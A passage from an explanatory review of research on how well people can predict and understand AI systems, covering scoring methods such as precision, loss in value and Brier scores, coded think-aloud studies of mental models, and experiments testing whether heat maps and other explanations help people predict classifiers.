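For example, if an explanation implies an answer to six of ten questions and the model gives that answer to five of the six, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, after removing common words such as "can". "Can eagles fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one of three words, a similarity of 0.33. If these were the only two questions, generality would be 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

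An explanation can have high generality and low precision, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly". This explanation has high generality because it implies answers to questions about penguins, ostriches and hundreds of other birds. If the model correctly answers that penguins and ostriches can't fly, that lowers the explanation's precision. "Bald eagles can fly" is likely to have high precision, but only because it applies to a few nearly identical questions. In Chen and colleagues' data, the two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048 across two datasets and all three ways of measuring similarity.

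Chen and colleagues tested whether precision could detect bad explanations by making models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect large differences in quality, though not necessarily small ones.

Mayne and colleagues point out that precision also lacks a no-explanation baseline. Precision scores depend on which questions count as simulatable, and annotators can disagree about this. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it did not, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Measures of generality based on shared words can mistake a rewording for a new topic.

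### Partial credit when there are many possible outputs

When a system has many possible outputs, some wrong predictions are closer than others. For free-text answers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses both exact match, which gives credit only for the same answer, and F1, which gives credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that appear in the actual answer and the share of the actual answer's words that appear in the prediction. If someone predicts "Office of Western Medicine" and the model answers "Western Medicine", the shares are 2/4 and 2/2, so F1 is 0.67. Word overlap is only a rough guide to meaning, since predicting "founded in 1890" when the model answers "founded in 1263" also scores 0.67.

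Games pose a similar problem, because a player may have dozens of possible moves. For *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. The participants watched an AI agent play a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, where four in a row wins. After three games, they predicted the agent's next move at four points.

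The agent estimated its chances of winning and losing for every square. One kind of chart showed how these estimates changed over time, a second placed a small chart on each square, and a third sorted the squares from best to worst. Koujalgi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups, one for each combination of the three charts, including none.

Koujalgi and colleagues scored predictions as right or wrong and found no significant differences between the eight groups. Of the 86 participants, 10 got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. A test can hardly distinguish between groups when almost everyone is wrong (a floor effect) or almost everyone is right (a ceiling effect).

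They then gave partial credit based on the agent's own estimates. The value *V* of a square was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing if it moved there:

loss in value = *V*(agent's move) − *V*(predicted move)

A correct prediction has a loss of zero, and so does any other move to which the agent gave the same value. Koujalgi and colleagues also calculated loss in rank, which is how many places the predicted move falls below the agent's move in the agent's ranking. At the first prediction, the agent's best square had a value of 0.2118 and the next best 0.2009. At the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Choosing the second-best square gave a loss in rank of 1 both times, but a loss in value of 0.0109 at the first prediction and 0.0427 at the second. Loss in value therefore penalizes a wrong prediction less when the agent gave the moves similar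 values.

Finally, they turned ranks into letter grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares and an F for anything below the top 16. At the second prediction, only three people chose the right square, so scoring exact matches produced a floor effect. Letter grades gave partial credit but produced a ceiling effect, because 61.6% of people chose the same A-grade square.

The new scores produced one significant difference. At the first prediction, people who had both the charts on the squares and the sorted chart chose squares that were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 places for people without explanations (*p* = 0.042). With four predictions to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the combination confused people.

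Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which 124 people each made 14 predictions about which of four quadrants a game-playing agent would attack. Some saw heatmaps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bar charts of the rewards it expected, some saw both, and some neither. In the first decision, the agent assigned its four options values of 31, −28, −284 and −313, so some wrong predictions were far worse than others. But the groups did not differ significantly in loss of value or rank, nor had they when the original researchers scored predictions as right or wrong.

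Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their methods remains unclear. Partial credit can distinguish near misses from bad guesses, but not groups whose members all make the same prediction. It also requires a system that assigns a value or probability to each possible output. And it brings back the problem of guessing the correct label, because when an agent plays well, someone who picks sensible moves will have a low loss even if they know nothing about that agent.

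### Whom the explanations helped

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to look for differences between users. Sixty-nine people with no background in AI predicted 17 moves by an agent in a similar game. Thirty-four saw the original explanations, and 35 saw a version redesigned to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on only one move, while loss in value showed visible differences on six.

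Participants' comments suggested that the effect depended on whether a list in the redesigned version was still current. The list showed the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. On three of the six moves, the game had not changed direction, so choosing from the list usually worked well. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list outdated, but people who had seen it still tended to choose from it. An average over all 17 moves would have combined the benefit with the harm.

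Hamid and colleagues also divided participants by problem-solving style. One group tended to be cautious with technology, less confident using it, and inclined to gather all the information before acting. On one move, the redesigned version made this group's predictions worse, while the others did well with both versions. On another, it helped this group and made no difference to the others. Women had significantly lower losses than men with both versions, a difference that right-or-wrong scoring did not reveal.

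These results show where explanations might be failing particular users, but most of them are provisional. Hamid and colleagues identified the six moves by looking at plots, and splitting 69 people by both version and style leaves an average of about 17 per group.

### Scoring confidence

Two people can predict a system equally well but differ in how well they know when they are likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called expected calibration error.

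Predictions need good discrimination, the ability to tell correct cases from incorrect ones, as well as good calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with two AI code reviewers. One gives every submission 70% confidence. If about 70% of submissions are correct, it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which submissions to check. The other gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%, so it also has good discrimination.

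The Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950, takes account of both qualities:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *pᵢ* is the stated probability that prediction *i* is right, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Σ sums over all the predictions. Lower scores are better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives reference values for yes-or-no questions: 0 is perfect, 0.25 is the score for always stating 50%, and 1 is the worst.

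Suppose three people each predict a spam filter's verdict on ten messages, and each gets seven right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.08 |
| Cleo | 95% | 95% | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.27 |

All three are 70% accurate. Ana is perfectly calibrated but can't tell her good predictions from her bad ones. Ben can tell his apart, so he knows which messages to check. Cleo scores worse than someone who always states 50%, because the score penalizes her three confident mistakes so heavily.

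People also can't improve their expected score by misstating their confidence. If Ana believes she has a 70% chance of being right, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70%, 0.25 if she states 50% and 0.30 if she states 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) calls the Brier score a proper scoring rule for this reason.

Brier scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of options. *ConfidenceBench* uses questions with four options, where a person who guesses and honestly states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. On a board with 36 squares, an equally honest guesser would score about 0.03, which looks excellent even though the guesser knows nothing about the agent. Reports therefore need to give accuracy beside the Brier score.

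Confidence matters because people act on it, for example when they decide whether to check an output. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants apparently became much surer of predictions that were still wrong more than a third of the time. A score based on accuracy alone would show only a slight benefit from the explanations.

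Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted a classifier's outputs and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those without explanations were slightly more confident on average (4.89 versus 4.75) and less accurate at any given level of confidence. The statistical test treated thousands of ratings as independent even though each person gave many of them, so the difference in confidence is less certain than it appears.

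Ratings like these can show whether confidence rises or falls, but not whether people are overconfident, because a 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular probability. To calculate calibration or a Brier score, researchers have to ask participants for the percentage chance that each prediction is right.

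## What do think-aloud protocols, interviews and questionnaires add?

A prediction test shows how often people are wrong about a system, but not which of their beliefs is wrong. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, illustrate this with an AI system that diagnoses diabetes. One user may not know that the system uses the time of day, which matters because meals affect blood sugar. Another may think it uses a factor that it ignores. A third may know all the relevant factors but misjudge how they relate to each other. These users could all make the same wrong prediction, but each would need a different explanation to correct it.

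To find the faulty belief, researchers have to get people to express what they believe. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, sort the methods into four families:

- The participant leads the talking, either by thinking aloud during a task or by explaining the system as if teaching it to someone ("teach-back").
- The researcher leads, with an interview or open-ended written questions.
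- The participant makes something, such as a drawing of the system or a sorted set of cards.
- The participant answers questions with fixed answers. This family includes prediction tests as well as comprehension questions.

### Turning words into a score

Comprehension questions are the easiest to score because each has a right answer. To score speech or writing, researchers usually draw up a list of true statements about the system and another of misconceptions. Coders then assign a label, called a code, to every remark in the transcript that matches an item on either list. Participants gain points for true statements and lose them for misconceptions.

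Suppose a spam filter judges messages by their layout and ignores individual words. It checks mail from everyone, including known contacts, and becomes more lenient towards similar messages when the user moves one out of the junk folder. A user thinks aloud while predicting what the filter will do with a newsletter from her cycling club. Two coders might score this invented transcript as follows:

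| What she says | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| "It's all columns and pictures, and that usually gets things blocked." | Correct: layout (+1) | Correct: layout (+1) |
| "The word 'free' in the subject might count against it too." | Incorrect: individual words (−1) | Uncertain (0) |
| "But I moved the last one out of junk, so it should have learned." | Correct: learns from moves (+1) | Correct: learns from moves (+1) |
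| "And the club's in my address book. It never blocks those." | Incorrect: exempts contacts (−1) | Incorrect: exempts contacts (−1) |
| "So it'll get through." | No code | No code |
| Total | 0 | +1 |

If the newsletter does get through, she would score full marks on a prediction test. But the transcript shows that she would also expect any invoice from a known contact to get through, and she would be wrong about some of them.

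The coders disagree about whether "might" expresses a belief. Two coders usually label a sample of the transcripts independently to check how common such disagreements are. One measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both coders applied by the number at least one of them applied. Here it is three out of five, or 60%. Published studies often report agreement above 80%, and one coder then labels the remaining transcripts. High agreement shows that the coders apply the list of codes in the same way, but not that the list describes the system correctly.

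The method also affects what researchers can conclude when a participant doesn't mention a belief. Someone thinking aloud may know that the filter learns from its user but have no reason to mention it. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions, so an omission is more informative. But a question such as "Does the filter learn from you?" may give the person a belief they didn't already have.

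Diagrams can show how beliefs connect. If a participant lists what affects a system, the researcher can spot missing and superfluous items, and if the participant also draws arrows between them, the researcher can see whether they have cause and effect the right way round. Schrills and Franke proposed a simpler way to collect the same information, in which people build rules from menus, such as "if blood glucose is above a certain level, fatigue makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely". The score would depend on how many elements and connections match the system's real rules. They had not yet tested the method.

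### The music recommender studies

*Tell me more?*, by Kulesza and colleagues, is an early model for this kind of measurement. Sixty-two people used an internet radio service for five days and steered its choices by rating songs or telling it what to prefer and avoid. All had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it determined whether two artists were similar and where it got the words it used to describe them.

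The researchers measured soundness, their term for accuracy, with six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the options they could rule out, which served as a measure of confidence from 1 to 4. The score was:

soundness = Σ(correctness*ᵢ* × confidence*ᵢ*)

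Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so scores run from −24 to +24, and a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong answers at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8.

The people who had the extra teaching scored significantly higher straight after the tutorial and again five days later. The difference remained when the researchers ignored confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using the recommender did not make up for missing the 15 minutes of extra teaching. However, the group without that teaching became more confident that they understood the recommender, with their average rating rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. The taught group's final average was 5.3, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the difference in understanding by the end.

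The soundness of people's mental models at the end of the five days did not predict how satisfied they were with their playlists. Improvement in their mental models over that time accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile they found adjusting the recommender.

Multiple-choice questions can reveal only the misconceptions that the question writers anticipated. In a later study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues played up to eight recommended songs to each of 17 participants and asked after every song why the participant thought the system had chosen it. This was closer to a structured interview than to free thinking aloud. Coders counted correct and incorrect remarks about the features the recommender used and the process it followed, subtracted the incorrect from the correct, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.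 Each code counted at most once per song, which limited the advantage of repeating a correct point. The coders' agreement on two complete transcripts was 83%.

The explanations were on paper and varied in how truthful and complete they were. People with the most truthful and complete set got three of the four highest scores, but each group had only four or five people, so this is merely suggestive. The transcripts were more revealing, because they showed that every participant at some point credited the recommender with information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. They did this even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. One had read the sheet several times before asking whether the computer took lyrics into account. A prediction score could have shown that such a person was making mistakes, but not that she was imagining an extra input.

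### Descriptions and predictions of the same agent

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) collected descriptions and predictions from the same people. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored these predictions with partial credit. None of the 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had taken an AI course or were studying computer science. They watched an agent that had learned by trial and error to control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent attacked an object in one of the four quadrants around it.

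One type of explanation, saliency maps, highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. The other, reward bars, showed how many points the agent expected from each option, split into six types, such as points for damaging enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. Participants saw the maps, the bars, both, or neither (the control group). At each decision point, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and any explanation of it. After all 14 decisions, they described the steps in the agent's method.

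Six researchers, including two of the agent's designers, developed the codes for these descriptions. A description earned 25 points for each of three ideas: that the agent behaves consistently, that it tries to maximize its score, and that it attacks enemies rather than friends. It earned 12.5 points each for saying that the agent prefers large targets and that it prefers healthy ones. It could also earn up to 10 extra points for each subtler observation and lose up to 15 for misconceptions. For example, a participant lost 15 points for saying that the agent tried to preserve its own tank. Two coders both coded the same fifth of the responses, with 90.2% agreement, and one of them coded the rest. The weights chosen for the extra points and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared.

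People who saw both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (*p* = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant benefit (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps did not reach significance (*p* = 0.086).

The coded descriptions also showed what people had learned. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own side, and learned to expect penalties from them. It stopped making random moves after training, but its estimates still included the penalties. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent became reckless when it was close to destruction, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

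The predictions gave no such clear ranking. Each group, including the control group, did best at several decision points. At three of them, people with both types of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. At two others, no group beat the 25% expected from random guessing. No group's accuracy improved over the session.

The two measures agreed most closely about enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, which surprised many participants. None of the six reward types was for damaging tanks, so participants could work this out from the reward bars. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, both groups that saw the bars predicted better than both groups that did not. One participant who saw the bars explained that destroying a base would earn more points than destroying a tank.

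At another decision point, a control-group participant correctly predicted the agent's target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". As a general rule, this contradicts the agent's preference for healthy targets, and the scoring scheme treated it as a misconception. The rule happened to work for this decision, so it would have raised the participant's prediction score. The same participant later gave low health as a reason to expect an attack on an enemy tank. Another participant, who saw both explanations, got the first of these two decisions wrong after trying to combine the agent's health, whether each object was friend or enemy, and the enemies' health.

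Participants can also earn description points by stating a general tendency, but predicting a move often requires deciding which of several tendencies will determine it. For example, a participant can know that the agent maximizes its score and still be unable to work out which of four targets is worth the most. Description scores may also reflect familiarity with games. In the control group, experience with strategy games correlated at 0.44 with description scores but only 0.09 with prediction scores, though these figures are imprecise because the group had about 30 people.

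The reasons that people wrote beside their predictions showed that some of them used an unexpected strategy, imagining what the agent's next explanation would look like instead of working out what the agent would do. People with reward bars did this at more than three of the 14 decisions on average, compared with one for people with only saliency maps. This did not clearly improve their predictions. People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only the maps. The group with both had more to take in than the other two groups combined, because it could look at four rows of saliency maps while the maps-only group had one. Its poor predictions at some decisions may therefore come from the amount of information rather than from combining the two types.

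### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rate their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work. They called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system also produce this illusion.

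The participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk estimated by a model that combined 100 decision trees. Shading showed how much each detail about the applicant raised or lowered the estimate. The shading was based on SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

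Participants explored the table, wrote an explanation of 50 to 100 words of how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and then saw how they had done. The online group also began with a version of the table that had no explanations. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew how important each feature was relative to the others, and 7 meant that they also understood individual values and how features interact. The average ratings were:

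| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. Participants had learned something, but much less than many of them believed. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered the ratings they had given after exploring the explanations.

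The fall at the last stage is weak evidence of an illusion, because anyone who finds out they got most of the questions wrong has good reason to lower their rating. The fall after writing an explanation is stronger evidence, since writing gave participants no new information about the model. That fall was significant only in the moderated group. The online group spent less time writing (6.7 minutes on average, against 10.9), and Chromik and colleagues suggest that they were thinking less carefully. The researchers also recruited the two groups differently, so the moderator may not explain the difference between them. The study had no baseline prediction test, so it can't show whether the explanations improved people's knowledge.

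The study had participants write explanations mainly to make them reflect, and its reported measure of actual understanding was the prediction test. Six of the moderated participants also thought aloud, and their comments suggest why people did badly. They looked for unusual cases and turned them into memorable rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. In doing so, they sometimes missed another feature, such as gender, that also affected the result. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value would always push the risk in the same direction. When they found an exception, they judged the model illogical rather than revising the assumption.

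### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

People can understand everything an explanation tells them and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used a comprehension questionnaire to test for this. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that classified patients as being at high or low risk of a disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

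- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's result would change as two features varied
- a statement of the smallest change that would have given a patient a different result
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk, because it gave each feature's importance without the direction of its effect.

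On the statements the explanations settled, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the smallest change and 50% with the model itself. On the statements the explanations did not settle, participants did best with the smallest change, at 39%, and significantly worse with the other three. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. People therefore tended to over-interpret the two explanations they understood best, the map and the bar chart.

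People could not rely on their confidence to detect these errors. When an explanation did not settle whether a statement was true, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation left it open. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not only when the explanation settled the statement. Xuan and colleagues used models simple enough for the explanations to be exactly faithful, so the errors came from how people read them.

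Part of the gap may come from the answer format. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to every statement of one kind and to none of the other, so participants reluctant to choose it would do badly where it was right and well where it was wrong. The questionnaire also measured understanding of the explanation rather than of the model. A participant who knows that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes may expect the model to reflect this, and may well be right, but the answer counts as an error because the belief did not come from the chart.

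### What people's own accounts can miss

Thinking aloud takes attention away from the task. Chromik and colleagues had only six people do it for this reason, citing a warning from Buçinca and colleagues that it may affect performance on demanding tasks. It could also improve performance, since putting a belief into words can expose a gap in it, as it seems to have done for the moderated group. Prediction scores from people who thought aloud are therefore not directly comparable with scores from people who worked in silence.

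Asking for reasons after each prediction interferes less, but people may give a reason that played no part in their decision. Even a sincere answer can be ambiguous. In the tank game, a participant who had seen saliency maps predicted an attack because "It's a small enemy fort with relatively lower HP" (health points). The coders recorded this as reasoning from the game board. Anderson and colleagues point out that the maps also covered size and health, so the participant may have been reasoning from what earlier maps had highlighted. People who saw only the maps cited the game board almost as often as the control group did, which could mean that they ignored the maps or that the coding failed to detect the maps' influence. Researchers can check a stated reason by seeing whether the person's later predictions follow from it.

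Deciding which beliefs are true is harder. Kulesza and colleagues had built their recommender and knew how it chose songs. The tank agent ran on small neural networks, and the scheme for scoring participants' beliefs about it started from four principles that its designers wanted it to follow. Those principles did not cover the fact that the agent wrongly treated harming its own side as a risk. The researchers had to investigate this behavior before they could give credit to the eight participants who noticed it, who would otherwise have earned nothing or lost points.

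Researchers rarely have even this much of an answer key for large neural networks. Schrills and Franke suggest using a mock system with known rules, where researchers can build in faults that might occur in practice. This makes coding possible, but the results may not carry over to real systems that don't follow a short list of rules. Without an answer key, researchers can still record how an explanation changes what people believe, but they can't tell whether the new beliefs are more accurate.

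### Chatbots and agents

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. Some evaluated how people understood a specific system, while others explored lay theories about a whole class, such as voice assistants. A study of lay theories can be useful without scoring anyone's accuracy. The review also found that the distinction between functional and structural models does not cover all the beliefs researchers look for, because people also understand AI systems by analogy or as if they were human. Such beliefs are hard to code. If someone thinks of a chatbot as an eager intern, a coder can't mark the comparison true or false, although it may lead to some good predictions and some bad ones.

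According to the review, the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did. This makes results hard to compare, because a drawing, an interview and a multiple-choice test may produce different accounts of the same person's understanding. A difference between two studies may therefore come from the method rather than from the people or the systems.

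Sanchez and colleagues argue that generative and agentic systems make this harder because they are opaque, adapt over time, and act for their users across files, applications and the web. An answer key for such a system could be out of date by the time coders use it. In the proposed workshop, researchers would practise eliciting one another's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator, using any method they choose. One of the open questions for discussion is whether results from different methods can be compared.

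Some beliefs about agents, though, are both important and easy to check. In an example from the proposal, a programmer believes that a coding agent can't read the files named in a project's .gitignore, which lists files for version-control software to leave out. If the belief is false, the programmer may unintentionally send sensitive data to another company. A researcher can score this belief as right or wrong by testing whether the agent reads such a file. The programmer's beliefs about why the agent rewrote a function in a particular way can't be tested as simply.

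## Do explanations help people predict classifiers?

Explanations have made some classifiers much easier to predict and others no easier. Researchers ran many of the best-known tests on image and text classifiers between 2018 and 2022, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly added detail about when explanations help. Some of the explanations were feature weights, rules or examples similar to the input, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Others were heat maps (or saliency maps), which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, or counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would have changed the output.

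### Heat maps on three image tasks

Hase and Bansal worked with text and tables and found only two clear benefits. Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test with images. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and based their main results on the 723 who passed the screening.

Each person did one of three tasks, in one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw the training images with heat maps, and each of these groups saw maps made by a different method. A baseline group saw no maps. The last group saw dummy maps, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw explanations of the test images, but participants could look back at the training examples instead of relying on memory.

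The tasks differed in what the classifier had learned:

- The classifier that told huskies from wolves had biased training photos, so it went by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal. It was wrong on half the images in the study.
- A classifier told apart leaves from two plant families. Their overall shapes don't distinguish them, so people had to look for finer details such as the veins and edges.
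- A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Here too, it was wrong on half the images.

The table shows average accuracy over the three test sessions, with the Utility score (where 1 means no difference) for the best method on each task.

| Task | No map | Uninformative map | Best method | Utility of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
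| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) | 1.00 |

Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves, three did for leaves, and none did for foxes. The uninformative maps did not produce similar gains, so having something extra to look at does not explain the benefits.

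No method was best on every task. Saliency, for example, had a Utility of only 1.06 for huskies and wolves but nearly tied for first on leaves. Each group had about 30 people, so some of these changes in ranking could be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues think heat maps failed on foxes because they show which part of an image a classifier uses but not which feature of that part matters. If the map of a husky photo highlights the snow, a person can guess the rule at once. Highlighting a fox's ears is less helpful because both kinds of fox have ears, and the map doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to their length, shape or colour.

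To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. This result fits the idea, but it comes from only three tasks. The fox classifier may also have had a more complicated rule than the others, and that alone could have made the maps useless.

### What people learn from feedback

To be useful, an explanation has to add to what people would learn anyway by watching the system. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared learning from explanations with learning from observation. The system was a visual question answering (VQA) model, which received an image and a question about it and chose one of 1,000 possible answers.

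Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its answer. The first 50 images were for training, during which some workers received feedback on each prediction. The other 50 were a test without feedback.

Feedback raised accuracy from 62.7% to about 76% for workers who predicted whether the system would be right, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for those who predicted its answers. Always giving the system's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%, so the second group had learned more than those common answers. They found out, for example, that the system usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and that it estimated the number of people from the general layout of the scene.

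None of the explanations made a significant difference to how well workers predicted the system, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it, or only during training. Some workers saw Grad-CAM heat maps, some saw attention maps of the image regions and words that the system weighted most heavily, and some saw a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

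The study split its 280 workers across two tasks and many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from explanations. But 50 examples with feedback produced gains of 13 and 30 points, and any explanation of this system would have had to improve on those gains.

### Predicting an output and changing it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested people on both predicting a classifier's output and changing it. To predict the output, a person has to judge how everything in the input will combine, but knowing one or two things that matter may be enough to change it.

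The classifiers in this study labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with almost 90% for the classifiers, so participants had few useful opinions of their own to rely on. For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in its label or changed it. They could not change what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not add that the staff were unfriendly.

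The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, saw the classifier's confidence change as they typed. On the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw explanations highlighting the words that mattered most. No group saw explanations on the ten test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so participants did not have to remember much for long.

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. One classifier was a linear model that added up a weight for each word. People who saw its weights guessed its labels with 54.5% accuracy, against 53.1% for people who saw no explanations. The other classifier was built on BERT, a language model from Google. Groups that saw explanations of it guessed with 55.7% to 60.5% accuracy, against 57.1% for people who saw none. These figures include guesses from the start of the study, before participants had seen many explanations, so they may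 understate what people had learned by the end.

One kind of explanation did help people in the editing task. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate the BERT classifier and used it to find the 20 words most associated with each label. One group of participants saw these 40 words during their training, along with highlighting based on the linear model's weights. On the test reviews, this group changed the classifier's label 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. LIME and integrated gradients, another common method for highlighting important words in a single review, did not help on the test reviews.

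The group with the word lists guessed labels no better than the other groups. Someone who knows that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" can delete them to make that label less likely, but to guess a review's label, they must weigh those words against the rest of the text. Participants in Anderson and colleagues' tank game had a similar problem when they knew an agent's general tendencies but not which of them would determine its next move. A prediction test can therefore miss partial knowledge that is good enough for some purposes.

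The format also seems to have mattered. The lists described the classifier as a whole, whereas people who saw only highlighted reviews had to work out the general pattern themselves. That may be why integrated gradients helped people edit the training reviews, where they could see the highlighting, but not the test reviews.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations helped people while they could see them but not afterwards. The study used a model that estimates house prices, so its output was a number rather than a class. The 236 participants were assigned to see no explanation, feature weights, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. One kind described a single altered house that would have received a different estimate. The other gave a range of values for each feature.

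Participants first estimated the true prices of houses after seeing the model's estimate and, in some groups, an explanation. Those who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. Participants then saw only the details of new houses and predicted the model's estimates. The groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of these predictions.

Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But anyone who saw the model's estimate could improve their own by staying close to it, and later in the study, the people who had seen ranges were more willing to let the model decide. The prediction task is a better test of people's mental models, and it showed no benefit.

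### How people read a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI system to classify an image as they would, and that they compare a heat map with the regions they would have highlighted themselves. If the map matches what they would highlight for a different label, they start to think the system chose that label.

The researchers turned this into a formula. For each possible label:

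belief after seeing the map ∝ belief before × *e*^(−λ(1 − *s*))

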